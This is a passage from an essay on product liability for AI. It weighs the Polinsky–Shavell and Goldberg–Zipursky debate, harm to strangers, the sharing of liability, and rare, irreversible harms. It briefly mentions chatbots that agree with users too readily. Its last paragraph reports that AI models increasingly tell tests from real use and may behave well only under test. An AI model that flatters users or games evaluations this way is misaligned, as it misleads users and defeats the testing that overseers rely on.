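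Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, called the evidence for this view "surprisingly scant". They said it consisted largely of anecdotes about products that lost sales after injuring people, some inconclusive studies and a little economic theory. They also objected that the view placed too much confidence in markets and regulators and left out the basic principle that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable.

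Goldberg and Zipursky stressed that accepting the argument would remove even a customer's right to sue over ordinary carelessness, leaving fewer grounds for a claim than English law recognised in 1842. They agreed that product liability is expensive and sometimes unpredictable, but thought these problems called for narrower reforms. Polinsky and Shavell defended their original position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010).

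Even if the sceptics are right about cars and drugs, their argument is weaker for AI. It depends on both market forces and regulation being strong, and AI does not yet face anything like the long-established rules for medicines. It also depends on people noticing problems with popular products, but a billion people can use a chatbot without realising that it agrees with them too readily.

Polinsky and Shavell themselves saw a stronger case for liability to strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because market forces do not penalise a firm for injuring people who are not its customers. The pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged and the women in Grok's pictures are strangers in this sense. On the sceptics' reasoning, the law should do more for them than for a disappointed owner of an AI Pin.

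Courts may struggle to decide who should pay. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies may share responsibility for an AI product, and that harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice. In Tsoy's model, dividing the existing liability between the provider and the firms does not affect safety. If the provider has to pay part of the damages, it charges the firms higher fees, and everyone invests as much as before.

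In the economic model, new liability has two opposing effects on investment in safety. It encourages investment by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the business less profitable. The first effect is larger when better training can prevent most of the accidents. A minimum safety requirement never reduces investment as long as the companies stay in the market, but a very strict one could make firms stop using the AI or drive out its provider. Subsidizing the provider's safety training would avoid this problem, at the taxpayer's expense.

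### Rare and irreversible harm

Market pressure works partly by trial and error. A product fails, people learn from it, and the firm or its customers change what they do. A user may never learn about a rare failure this way.

Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in every million tasks, and a woman gives it 1,000 tasks a year. After ten years, she has a 99% chance of never having seen the mistake. If the agent made the mistake ten times as often, she would still have about a 90% chance. So ten years without a disaster is very little evidence of which agent she has.

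A company with ten million such customers would see about 10,000 of these disasters a year, so it could measure the risk accurately. If it had to report them, regulators and buyers could learn from them too. Rare harm can therefore produce market pressure when enough people use a product and someone combines and publishes their experiences.

User pressure does not protect people from harm that is both irreversible and very large. Askell and colleagues warned that a "wait and see" approach exposes consumers and the public to the failures they would have to learn from, and expected this danger to grow as AI becomes more capable and people rely on it for more important work. If an AI system shut down a country's electricity supply for months, people might well abandon the product, but only after the outage had caused deaths.

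The threat of paying damages is also weaker for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a product has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its maker is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million a year. If the company cares only about money, it will refuse to spend $1 billion a year to remove the risk, even though this would save society ten times as much. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but Askell and colleagues point out that some losses may be too large for insurers to cover.

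Protection against such harm has to come before release, from testing and from rules that bar companies from selling products that fail. But Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass.
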